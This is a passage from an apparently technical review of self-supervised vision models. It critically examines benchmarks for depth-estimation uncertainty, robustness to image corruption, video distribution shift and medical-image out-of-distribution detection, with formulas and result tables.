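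Self-teaching avoids this problem. A first network learns depth from reconstruction, and a second network of the same design learns to copy its depth maps. The loss has the same form, but $e$ is now the difference between the two networks' depths, so the loss no longer involves the camera's movement. However, the second network can copy the first network's consistent mistakes with high confidence.

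### Sparsification: removing the most uncertain pixels first

A useful uncertainty estimate should be high where the predicted depth is wrong. To test this, Poggi and colleagues sorted the pixels of each image by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain 2% at a time and recomputed the error of the rest. The faster the error falls, the better the estimate. Removing pixels in order of their true error, largest first, gives the fastest possible fall.

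Let $\varepsilon_u(f)$ be the remaining error after removing a fraction $f$ of the pixels by uncertainty, and $\varepsilon_o(f)$ the remaining error after removing the same fraction by true error. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is

$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \bigl(\varepsilon_u(f) - \varepsilon_o(f)\bigr)\,df$$

and lower is better. A companion score, the area under the random gain (AURG), measures how far $\varepsilon_u$ lies below the flat line that random removal would give. An AURG of 0 means the uncertainties are no better than chance.

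Suppose an image has four pixels with errors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network is most uncertain about the second pixel, then the first, third and fourth.

| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error, by uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Remaining error, by true error | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the gap over the four steps gives an AUSE of 0.025. Random removal would leave the error at 0.30 on average, so the AURG is 0.0875.

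### Which estimates did best

The table gives AUSE for the relative depth error, which is the error divided by the true depth. It omits the combinations with snapshots, whose scores were almost the same as those with ensembles.

| AUSE | Video | Stereo | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Dropout | 0.065 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Snapshots | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Ensemble | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
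| Forecast of reconstruction error | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Self-teaching | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Ensemble with log-likelihood | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Ensemble with self-teaching | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Self-teaching did better than log-likelihood whenever the network had to learn the camera's movement. With stereo pairs, where the movement is known, the two methods tied on relative error, but log-likelihood did better when Poggi and colleagues measured the error in metres (an AUSE of 0.94 against 1.68). Adding an ensemble to self-teaching with video lowered AUSE by only 0.001 and required nine training runs instead of two.

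Ensembles held up best in the classification tests by Ovadia and colleagues, but on their own they were almost useless for estimating uncertainty when the networks were trained on video (AURG 0.001). Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the unknown scale. If two networks settle on different scales, their depths differ even where both have the shape of the scene right.

They also conclude that dropout works well with video, but this is true only for errors in metres. For relative error, its AURG was 0.000. Dropout also made the depth estimates less accurate, raising their relative error from 0.090 to 0.101.

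*Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025) later reported better scores for networks trained on video, including self-supervised ones, by estimating uncertainty from gradients computed after training.

### The right order but the wrong size

AUSE and AURG, like AUROC, ignore the size of the uncertainties. Marsal, Chabot and colleagues (2023) objected in *MonoProb* that such scores measure only how well the uncertainties are ordered within an image. A car's control system must distinguish an obstacle whose distance is uncertain by one metre from one whose distance is uncertain by ten.

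Their method, MonoProb, predicts a mean depth and a standard deviation for each pixel. During training, the program tries nine depths from this distribution, rebuilds the picture with each, and compares the weighted average with the real picture. The standard deviation is meant to tell how large the depth error will be. To test this, Marsal and colleagues introduced the absolute relative uncertainty (ARU),

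$$\mathrm{ARU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|u_i - e_i|}{d_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the uncertainty, $e_i$ the size of the depth error and $d_i$ the true depth at pixel $i$. With video training, MonoProb scored 0.064 and self-teaching 0.074, and lower is better. MonoProb needed one training run for this instead of two, and its AUSE was about the same (0.031 against 0.030).

The difference was larger on nuScenes, another set of street images that neither network was trained on. The relative depth error rose to about 0.22 for both. Self-teaching's AURG fell from 0.026 on KITTI to 0.009, so its uncertainties were barely better than chance, while MonoProb's reached 0.053.

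MonoProb's uncertainties are still too small. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, measured the ratio

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{median}(e_i/u_i)}{0.6745}$$

Half the errors in a normal distribution are smaller than 0.6745 standard deviations, so the divisor makes $r$ equal 1 when the uncertainties are the right size. For MonoProb, $r$ was 1.94 overall and about 3 for the nearest objects. Every uncertainty estimate that Kim and Huang tested on KITTI was too large or too small, with ratios between 0.6 and 6. Some came from systems trained with depth labels, so the problem is not unique to self-supervision.

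They also found that ARU rewards uncertainties that are too small. Multiplying MonoProb's uncertainties by a constant fitted to LiDAR measurements improved the ratio to 0.90 but worsened ARU from 0.067 to 0.088. Under ARU's formula, a network that gave an uncertainty of 0 everywhere would score its relative depth error, which was 0.092 here, so the rescaled uncertainties score only slightly better than having none.

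Kim and Huang propose a correction that needs no depth labels. They compute depths from stereo pairs with a conventional matching program, compare them with the network's depths, and multiply all uncertainties by the constant that brings this ratio to 1. After the correction, MonoProb's ratio was 0.96 when measured against LiDAR. For 16 of 17 estimates, the constant was within 8% of the one fitted to LiDAR.

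A single constant can't correct MonoProb's uncertainty at every level, because the error grows only 5.5-fold when the uncertainty grows tenfold. Kim and Huang therefore also retrained the uncertainty to predict where the network disagrees with a second self-supervised network of another design. Together with a new constant, this brought the ratio for the nearest objects to 0.96. The retrained uncertainty can't detect mistakes that both networks make. The constant also has to be measured again for each new dataset. nuScenes has no stereo pairs, so Kim and Huang had to reuse the constant from KITTI, and MonoProb's ratio there was 1.4.

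### RoboDepth: eighteen corruptions

All of these uncertainty tests used ordinary street images. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurate depth estimates stay when the images are damaged. It added darkness, a reduced number of colours and ISO noise (the grain of a camera set to high sensitivity) to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, and sorted all 18 into three groups: weather and lighting, sensor and movement, and data and processing. Applying each corruption at five strengths gives 62,730 test images, called KITTI-C. A second set, NYUDepth2-C, has indoor images corrupted at four strengths and leaves out fog, frost and snow.

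The depth estimation error (DEE) combines the relative error with $\delta_1$, the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one:

$$\mathrm{DEE} = \frac{\text{relative error} + (1 - \delta_1)}{2}$$

Monodepth2 has a relative error of 0.115 and a $\delta_1$ of 0.877 on clean images, so its DEE is 0.119. Kong and colleagues use DEE to compute a mean corruption error, scaled so that Monodepth2 scores 100, and a resilience rate, which is the average $1-\mathrm{DEE}$ on corrupted images divided by $1-\mathrm{DEE}$ on clean images. The table shows some of the 32 self-supervised networks they tested on KITTI-C.

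| Network and training images | DEE, clean | DEE, corrupted | Mean corruption error | Resilience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, video | 0.119 | 0.256 | 100.0 | 84.5% |
| Monodepth2, stereo | 0.123 | 0.307 | 117.7 | 79.1% |
| Monodepth2, both | 0.116 | 0.334 | 124.3 | 75.4% |
| RA-Depth, video | 0.096 | 0.288 | 112.7 | 78.8% |
| MonoViT, video | 0.099 | 0.197 | 79.3 | 89.2% |
| MonoViT, both | 0.098 | 0.184 | 75.4 | 90.5% |

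Corrupting the images more than doubled Monodepth2's average error. Brightening them hardly affected the error (0.130), but adding snow raised it to 0.511. Accuracy on clean images predicted robustness poorly. RA-Depth was among the best networks on clean images but did worse than Monodepth2 on corrupted ones. MonoViT, which includes transformer layers, did best on corrupted images.

The resilience rate, like the shift sensitivity of Shi and colleagues, can make a weak network look robust. Among the indoor networks, SimIPU without pre-training retained 92.5% of its performance, compared with 85.8% for the baseline, AdaBins, but its average error on corrupted images was 0.419, compared with 0.238 for AdaBins.

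Kong and colleagues conclude that training on video alone gives more robust networks than training with stereo pairs. That holds for Monodepth2 in the table, but MonoViT was more robust when trained on both video and stereo pairs.

They also report that self-supervised networks are less sensitive than supervised ones to lighting changes and motion blur. The evidence for this is weak. All 32 self-supervised networks were tested on outdoor images and all 10 supervised ones on indoor images, so the two groups differed in scenes and corruption strengths as well as training. Most of the self-supervised networks were also pre-trained on ImageNet. Without this pre-training, Monodepth2's mean corruption error on video was 119.8 instead of 100, so some of the robustness probably comes from ImageNet's labels.

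### The challenge and its ban on the test corruptions

*The RoboDepth Challenge* (Kong, Niu and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition run by the benchmark's makers. In the self-supervised track, 137 teams registered and made 684 valid submissions. They could train only on KITTI's training images. The rules banned training with any of the 18 corruptions or the basic operations that make them up, and the organisers checked the teams' code.

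The winning team reached a relative error of 0.121 on corrupted images, against 0.221 for Monodepth2. In the team's published tests, replacing Monodepth2 with a network similar to MonoViT lowered the error to 0.170. Training on randomly altered images then lowered it to 0.146, and adding a loss that penalised differences between the depth maps for the clean and altered versions of an image lowered it to 0.121. To comply with the ban, the team removed changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from its set of alterations and used no noise or blur, so the gain didn't come from training on the test corruptions.

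This is less clear for the runners-up, who cleaned each test image with an image-restoration network before estimating depth. Such networks usually learn by removing noise or blur from damaged images, so a system can benefit from training on similar corruptions even if its depth network was not trained on them.

Researchers still use KITTI-C, now often alongside photographs taken in poor real-world conditions. *OpenDepth* (2026), for example, combines KITTI-C with night images from nuScenes and foggy, rainy and cloudy scenes from DrivingStereo, another driving dataset.

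## Video: changes of scene, viewpoint, action and task

In a video, the movement can change while every frame looks normal. A clip of somebody opening a door shows the door closing when played backwards. A clip can also run faster than the training clips or freeze halfway. Changes of background, viewpoint and actor occur in photographs too, but in video they help show whether a network has learned the movement or only the setting. A network that recognises driving by the car will fail on a mime who turns an imaginary steering wheel. The set of actions can also change, from broad classes such as gymnastics to several kinds of leap within one floor routine, or to actions absent from the training data.

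### SEVERE: whether the usual ranking holds

For years, developers pre-trained video networks on Kinetics-400, a large collection of YouTube clips of 400 human actions, and compared them after fine-tuning on UCF-101, which also comes from YouTube and shares many of the same actions. *How Severe is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?* (Thoker, Doughty and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the ranking on UCF-101 holds elsewhere. The paper turns part of its experiments into the SEVERE benchmark, which varies the type of video, the number of labelled clips, how finely the actions are distinguished, and the task.

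They downloaded nine self-supervised networks that shared one convolutional design, R(2+1)D-18, and had all learned from Kinetics-400. They then fine-tuned each network on seven datasets. The table shows some of the results:

- Something-Something v2 shows people handling objects, and often only the direction of movement distinguishes two actions.
- EPIC-Kitchens-100 contains first-person cooking videos.
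- The leaps come from FineGym, a gymnastics dataset.
- Charades clips can have several labels, so the score is mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks the right labels above the wrong ones.

| Pre-training | What the network learns to do | UCF-101 | Something-Something | EPIC-Kitchens | UCF-101, 1,000 clips | Leaps | Charades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.3 | 57.1 | 25.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 | 7.9 |
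| MoCo | match altered copies of a clip | 83.3 | 57.1 | 26.4 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 8.3 |
| VideoMoCo | the same, with frames missing | 84.9 | 59.0 | 43.6 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 10.5 |
| SeLaVi | group clips by picture and sound | 85.2 | 56.2 | 33.8 | 69.0 | 51.3 | 8.4 |
| Pretext-Contrast | match clips and name the alteration | 87.7 | 56.9 | 34.3 | 64.6 | 66.1 | 8.9 |
| RSPNet | match clips and compare speeds | 88.7 | 59.0 | 42.7 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 9.0 |
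| AVID-CMA | match picture and sound | 88.8 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 8.2 |
| CtP | track a patch across the clip | 90.1 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 61.0 | 79.1 | 9.6 |
| TCLR | tell moments of one video apart | 90.8 | 59.8 | 36.2 | 72.6 | 60.7 | 12.2 |
| GDT | match picture and sound, tell moments apart | 91.3 | 58.0 | 37.3 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 8.5 |
| Supervised | name the action | 93.9 | 60.8 | 47.7 | 86.6 | 79.0 | 23.5 |

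A method's rank on UCF-101 poorly predicts its rank on the other datasets. Across the nine methods, the UCF-101 ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the Something-Something ranking and 0.3 with the EPIC-Kitchens ranking. VideoMoCo was second from last on UCF-101 but best on EPIC-Kitchens. AVID-CMA did well on UCF-101, but on Something-Something it scored 5 points lower than a network with no pre-training. On NTU-60, another human-action dataset, all nine methods scored between 92.8% and 94.3%, so their order there is not very informative.

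The training task plausibly explains some of the reversals. GDT learns to treat a clip and its reversed version as the same. Thoker and colleagues think this hurts it when it has to distinguish moving something left from moving it right. CtP is trained to follow a moving patch and ignore the background. It led the other self-supervised networks by 11 points on gymnastic leaps, where the background gives little information about the action.

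Changing the task also changed the ranking of the networks. RSPNet was better than the supervised network at telling whether a UCF-101 clip was running forwards or backwards (87.0% against 77.0%), and GDT was slightly better than the supervised network at counting repeated movements. When both the task and the type of video changed, as in Charades, the supervised network did much better than the self-supervised ones.

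Supervised pre-training did best in most of these comparisons, but its lead with 1,000 labelled UCF-101 clips is partly due to having already learned many of the same actions from Kinetics labels. SEVERE also trains every network on labelled clips from the new dataset, so it measures how well features adapt rather than how well an already trained classifier performs under a shift.

### Transformers on the same tests

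*SEVERE++* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added twelve transformers, seven of which learned from video alone by predicting hidden parts of it. After fine-tuning, all seven beat a supervised transformer on Something-Something (68.0–71.1% against 59.5%) and on FineGym's 99 classes (82.5–90.7% against 76.5%). Their ranking also changed less from one dataset to another.

The supervised transformer was a weak baseline, so this result does not clearly reverse the 2022 one. It scored lower than the older supervised convolutional network on both datasets, by more than 15 points on FineGym. With a linear probe on UCF-101, the supervised transformer reached 92.4%, and the best masked transformer, SIGMA, reached 80.7%. SIGMA predicts features of the hidden parts of a video. VideoMAE, which predicts their pixels, reached 58.6%.

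Developers of new methods still use SEVERE, for instance in *Structured-Noise Masked Modeling for Video, Audio and Beyond* (2025).

### Equal pre-training and noisy clips

Different groups had trained the nine networks in SEVERE, for different lengths of time and with different augmentations. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Analysis on Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning*, kept these settings equal while varying the amount of data, the difficulty of the training task, the type of video and the noise. Scores depend heavily on these settings. CVRL, a contrastive method, reached 94.4% on UCF-101 in its own paper but 61.2% in this study, after pre-training on 50,000 Kinetics clips. RSPNet reached 78.0% under the same conditions.

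To test the effect of the type of pre-training video, the researchers pre-trained networks on either Kinetics, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action, or Something-Something, where movement matters more. They then fine-tuned the networks on UCF-101 and on Diving48, a set of diving videos. CVRL, which relies mainly on appearance, lost 40% of its accuracy on UCF-101 and 30% on Diving48 when pre-trained on Something-Something instead of Kinetics. A network trained to put shuffled clips in order did better with Something-Something, losing 15% on UCF-101 and 10% on Diving48 when pre-trained on Kinetics instead. RSPNet did best in all four combinations of pre-training and fine-tuning datasets.

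Kumar and colleagues conclude that tasks combining space and time produce better features whatever the data, but their evidence comes from one method, RSPNet. Playback-rate prediction also combines space and time, and it scored only 46.2% in the main comparison, so the result may be due more to RSPNet than to combining space and time.

The noise test added four kinds of noise to UCF-101's test clips and measured what share of its accuracy on clean clips each network lost. The three tasks on the left are non-contrastive.

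| Accuracy lost | Rotation | Clip order | Playback rate | CVRL | TDL | RSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(2+1)D | 10.7% | 19.0% | 70.1% | 78.4% | 26.7% | 68.8% |
| ShuffleNet, a smaller network | 28.3% | 28.4% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 43.5% | 28.6% |

On average, the contrastive methods lost more with both networks (58% against 33%, and 41% against 27%). The paper recommends non-contrastive tasks where robustness matters. However, the differences within each group are as large as the difference between them, and playback-rate prediction went from one of the worst results to the best when the network changed. (The paper's text calls it the least robust method, although CVRL lost more.)

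Relative losses also make networks that started with low accuracy look better. With ShuffleNet, rotation prediction and RSPNet both lost just over 28% of their accuracy. If these were the networks from the main comparison, RSPNet classified about 49% of the noisy clips correctly, while rotation prediction got only 17% right even on clean clips.

### Natural shifts without new labels

Developers with a classifier already in use need to know how it handles new conditions before anyone has labelled new clips. Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad (2023) tested this in *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts*, using six image methods that they adapted to video and pre-trained on Kinetics-400 with the same transformer design and batch size. The six were the contrastive SimCLR and MoCo, the masked autoencoder MAE, and the non-contrastive BYOL, SimSiam and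 DINO, which match views of one video without comparing it with others. For each shift, the researchers trained a classifier on familiar clips and tested it on shifted ones.

They also tested actions with no training clips. Each network learned to match clips with word vectors for action names, so that it could later choose among new names. Sarkar's doctoral thesis, *Multimodal Learning from Videos* (2025), reprints the study with all of these results. The table gives scores on shifted clips after fine-tuning and leaves out SimSiam and DINO, which did not lead on any of these tests.

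| Shift | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimed actions, 10 classes | 41.2 | 35.3 | 39.0 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Mimed actions, 50 classes | 19.0 | 19.1 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 26.0 |
| First-person view | 13.6 | 15.6 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 14.2 |
| Low-resolution surveillance camera | 24.5 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 24.7 | 29.1 |
| Computer-game figures from above | 44.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 56.2 | 61.1 |
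| Animals instead of people | 69.6 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| Other dataset, UCF-101 to HMDB-51 | 56.3 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 55.3 |
| Other dataset, HMDB-51 to UCF-101 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 |
| Unseen actions, UCF-101 | 37.4 | 40.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 42.1 |
| Unseen actions, HMDB-51 | 19.0 | 24.9 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

In the ten-class test, every network scored above 92% on ordinary clips, but none scored above 41.2% on mimed ones. Sarkar and colleagues identify MAE and supervised training as the most robust on mimed clips. The ten-class test ended in a three-way tie, so MAE's five-point lead with 50 classes is better evidence for it. MAE had that lead only with fine-tuning. With a linear probe, it came last of the seven networks, at 12.3%.

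The researchers think this is because the other five methods learn to give similar embeddings to clips from different moments of a video, which teaches them to ignore whatever changed in between. In a small experiment that supports this explanation, they clustered the embeddings of videos in which toys turned or slid in various directions. MAE and the supervised network separated the movements best but were worst at recognising the toys.

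Contrastive methods did best on the first-person and top-down views. The top-down result is more convincing because SimCLR led the supervised network by almost 19 points, while first-person scores were low even on familiar clips and differed by only 2.5 points. MAE did best on surveillance footage, possibly because it is robust to low resolution. When the researchers shrank images in steps from 112 to 16 pixels a side, MAE's accuracy changed less than the other networks' did.

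With unseen actions, every self-supervised network beat the supervised one. The supervised network was also less accurate on familiar Kinetics clips in this set-up (59.0% against 64.3–69.8%), so it may have been weaker overall.

Fine-tuning raised average scores on shifted clips from 31.5% with a linear probe to 37.4%. This differs from the image tests in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy under shift. But when the researchers froze, shuffled or reversed the frames, the contrastive and non-contrastive networks did better without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made these networks more sensitive to the order of events.

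### Recognising that an action is unknown

Of the three benchmarks, only that of Sarkar and colleagues tests uncertainty, and it does so through open-set recognition. The network has to classify known actions and also notice when a clip shows an action outside its list. The training loss comes from evidential learning, which *Enlarging Instance Specific and Class Specific Information for Open Set Action Recognition* (2023) describes as a way to calculate uncertainty for this task. In the usual form, the network gives each of $K$ classes an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$, and the uncertainty is

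$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

With ten classes, no evidence at all gives an uncertainty of 1, and a total of 90 gives 0.1.

When the known actions came from UCF-101 and the unknown ones from HMDB-51, fine-tuned MoCo reached an AUROC of 85.2, SimCLR 84.3, the supervised network 77.7 and MAE 73.1. With the 400 Kinetics classes as the known actions, contrastive methods still scored highest, but no network exceeded 63.0.

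Frozen networks with a linear classifier gave a very different order:

| Frozen network | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, evidential loss | AUROC for unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 84.1 | 11.6 | 49.9 |
| MoCo | 84.9 | 32.7 | 50.7 |
| BYOL | 85.4 | 63.7 | 56.0 |
| MAE | 76.2 | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| SimSiam | 82.5 | 79.5 | 73.7 |
| Supervised | 81.7 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| DINO | 80.9 | 80.4 | 79.4 |

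Sarkar infers a trade-off in which networks that recognise known actions well are overconfident and so miss unknown ones. A simpler explanation is that training with the evidential loss largely failed for SimCLR, whose classifier was then right on only 11.6% of known actions (middle column). A classifier that can't recognise known actions is unlikely to notice unknown ones. Among the classifiers trained with this loss, higher accuracy on known actions went with a higher AUROC. The apparent trade-off comes from comparing the AUROC of one classifier with the accuracy of another.

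None of the three benchmarks includes ECE or NLL in its main results, so they leave open how well calibrated video networks are.

### V-JEPA 2 and other current models

V-JEPA is a family of video models from Meta that learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. SEVERE++ does not include V-JEPA, but *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tests three versions of it under six kinds of corruption, using 1,653 clips from EGTEA, a dataset of first-person cooking videos. Retention is accuracy on corrupted clips divided by accuracy on clean ones, averaged over three corruption strengths.

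| Model | Clean accuracy | Retention | Retention without elastic distortion | Accuracy at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 0.872 | 0.972 | 62.9% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 0.857 | 0.939 | 56.6% |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 0.874 | 0.931 | 48.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 0.810 | 0.902 | 37.0% |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 0.663 | 0.704 | 14.9% |

V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every strength. The claim that models with higher clean accuracy keep a larger share of it holds across all five models only if elastic distortion is excluded. Elastic distortion bends the picture, and it badly hurt every model. When it is included, V-JEPA 1 kept as large a share of its accuracy as V-JEPA 2.1.

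The paper also reports a cosine similarity for each model's embeddings, apparently between clean and corrupted clips. VideoPrism had the highest similarity, at 0.994, but lost the largest share of its accuracy. High similarity therefore does not prove that a model is robust, because its embeddings of different actions may be just as similar to each other.

V-JEPA's lead over VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, is consistent with SIGMA's advantage over VideoMAE in the linear probes of Thoker and colleagues. But the V-JEPA comparison uses finished models that differ in more than their training task, and it has no supervised baseline. It also tests only artificial damage to the picture, so it can't show how V-JEPA 2 would perform on videos of mimes, animals or unknown actions.

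## Medical scans: accuracy across datasets and detection of unfamiliar images

Hospitals hold large archives of unlabelled scans, so medicine is an obvious use for self-supervised learning. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş et al., 2024) compared eight self-supervised methods on accuracy, on detecting images from other datasets, and on transfer to other kinds of scan. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, did well on all three when pre-training started from random weights, but lost its lead in accuracy when pre-training started from ImageNet weights.

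### Datasets, methods and starting weights

The images come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical datasets in a common format. Bundele and colleagues had limited computer memory, so they used images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | colon tissue under a microscope | 9 | 89,996 |
| Derma | magnified photographs of skin | 7 | 7,007 |
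| OCT | cross-sections of the retina | 4 | 97,477 |
| Pneumonia | chest X-rays | 2 | 4,708 |
| Retina | photographs of the back of the eye | 5 | 1,080 |
| Breast | ultrasound | 2 | 546 |
| Blood | blood cells under a microscope | 8 | 11,959 |
| Tissue | kidney cells under a microscope | 8 | 165,466 |
| OrganA, OrganC, OrganS | abdominal CT, sliced in three directions | 11 | 34,581, 13,000 and 13,940 |

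All eight methods learn by comparing distorted copies of images:

- SimCLR, MoCo v3 and NNCLR are contrastive. NNCLR also counts an image's nearest neighbour as a match.
- BYOL and DINO use self-distillation.
- ReSSL makes two copies of an image agree on how similar they are to other images.
- VICReg and Barlow Twins make the embeddings of two copies agree while keeping the numbers within an embedding from duplicating one another.

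The benchmark includes no reconstruction method such as MAE.

Bundele and colleagues ran each method on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-Small, a transformer of similar size. They started pre-training on the medical images from either random weights or weights from supervised training on ImageNet. For four methods, they also tried weights from self-supervised training on ImageNet. They then trained a linear probe on 1%, 10% or all of the labels. The supervised baseline was trained on all the labels, starting from random or ImageNet weights.

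### Accuracy on the training domain

The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy with all the labels. "Best of eight" is whichever self-supervised method scored highest on that dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | Supervised, random start | MoCo v3, random start | Best of eight, random start | Supervised, ImageNet start | Best of eight, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 91.5 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
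| Derma | 74.7 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 79.3 |
| OCT | 83.1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 83.0 |
| Pneumonia | 84.3 | 87.3 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| Retina | 52.1 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Breast | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Blood | 97.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Tissue | 70.0 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 60.7 |
| OrganA | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| OrganC | 90.1 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
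| OrganS | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 80.6 |

According to the paper, self-supervised learning beat supervised learning on 7 of the 11 datasets when both started from random weights. That count compares one supervised network with the best of eight self-supervised ones on each dataset, and four of the seven leads are smaller than half a point. MoCo v3 by itself beat the supervised network on four datasets.

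With ImageNet weights, the supervised network led on five datasets. The best self-supervised method led on Pneumonia, Retina and Breast, the three with the fewest training images, and the two were within 0.1 points of each other on the rest. The supervised network had an advantage because all its weights could be adjusted during training, while the self-supervised encoders stayed frozen. Fine-tuning those encoders might have narrowed the supervised network's 11-point lead on Tissue.

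The starting weights also changed the ranking of the self-supervised methods. MoCo v3 was the best of the eight on five datasets when training started from random weights, but on none when it started from ImageNet weights. Switching to ImageNet weights raised DINO's accuracy on Blood from 82.9% to 98.4% and made DINO the best method on three datasets. Results did not differ significantly between ImageNet weights trained with labels and those trained without.

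On the Breast dataset, a classifier that always predicted the more common class would score about 73.1%. Five of the eight methods scored between 70.4% and 73.5% when trained from randomly initialized weights, so they had learned almost nothing useful from the 546 training images.

With ImageNet weights and 1% of the labels (about 120 cells), DINO still reached 96.8% on Blood, but on OrganS it fell from 78.5% to 63.2%. The ResNet-50 results for 1% and 10% of the labels include no supervised network trained on the same few examples, so they rank the self-supervised methods but don't show how much self-supervision helps when labels are scarce, which is the main reason for using it in medicine.

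### Detecting images from other datasets

To detect unfamiliar images, Bundele and colleagues measured how far an image's embedding $f(x)$ lies from the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data. They used the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(x,c) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how widely the training embeddings spread around their class averages. The distance to the nearest class measures how unfamiliar the image is. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 1. An image 4 units from the class average in the first number has a distance of 2, and one 4 units away in the second has a distance of 4, because training images rarely vary that much in the second number. Computing the class averages takes labels, so the detector as a whole is not label-free.

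Each encoder had to distinguish its own dataset from each of the other ten, for 110 tests per method. With ResNet-50 and random starting weights, NNCLR and MoCo v3 had the highest average AUROC. In a further test on OrganA images at 224 by 224 pixels, MoCo v3 scored 0.93, DINO 0.91, BYOL 0.90 and SimCLR 0.82.

ViT-Small detected unfamiliar images better than ResNet-50 with every method, although ResNet-50 was usually the more accurate classifier. Starting from ImageNet weights raised accuracy but often made detection worse. ResNet-50 networks trained with MoCo v3, SimCLR, ReSSL and VICReg all detected unfamiliar images better when they started from random weights. A developer who chose a network by its accuracy could therefore get a worse detector.

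The paper also reports significant differences on five datasets between ImageNet weights learned with labels and those learned without them. But all five printed 95% intervals include zero, so they don't support this. On Breast, for example, the difference is −0.12 ± 0.18.

Many of the 110 tests are easy. Four of the datasets contain colour images and seven contain greyscale ones, so in 56 tests a program could separate the two sources by checking only for colour. Others pair chest X-rays with ultrasound, or eye scans with CT. The six most similar pairs come from the three CT datasets, which show the same organs from different directions. No pair keeps the kind of image the same and changes only the scanner, or only adds a disease missing from the training data. A high average AUROC therefore doesn't show that a network would detect such a change.

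Low scores are more informative. SimCLR's 0.82 means that in nearly one comparison in five, the detector rated a familiar CT slice as more unusual than an image from another dataset. Images from the other two CT sets may account for many of these errors.

Bundele and colleagues also pre-trained networks on mixtures of datasets. A mixture of CT, chest X-rays and colon tissue improved detection for most pairs, while a mixture of the three CT sets generally made it worse. Only the CT mixture clearly improved accuracy. Pre-training on very different kinds of image probably makes a network better at telling such kinds apart, which is what most of these tests measure.

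### Transfer between datasets

For the transfer test, the researchers pre-trained an encoder on one dataset, froze it and trained a linear classifier on another dataset with that dataset's labels. They compared the result with an encoder pre-trained on the second dataset itself:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{transfer}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{own}}}$$

SimCLR and MoCo v3 each had the smallest drop for four of the eleven source datasets. Averaged over all sources, the drop was 10.2% for SimCLR, 10.3% for MoCo v3 and about 14% for NNCLR, Barlow Twins and ReSSL. The methods differed most when the source was small. For encoders pre-trained on Breast, the drop was 12.6% with SimCLR, 23.2% with MoCo v3 and 43.0% with ReSSL.

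Barlow Twins had the smallest drop of all, 3.3%, when its encoder trained on Path was used on Blood. But its encoder trained on Blood reached only 64.4% accuracy, which left little room for a drop. The test also trains a new classifier on labelled images, as SEVERE does for video, so it doesn't show how well an existing classifier would work on images from a new hospital.

Starting from ImageNet weights improved transfer to all eleven datasets and usually improved accuracy as well. Most developers would therefore start from ImageNet weights, so MoCo v3's strong all-round performance when trained from random weights is of limited use to them.

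### Two earlier studies with opposite conclusions

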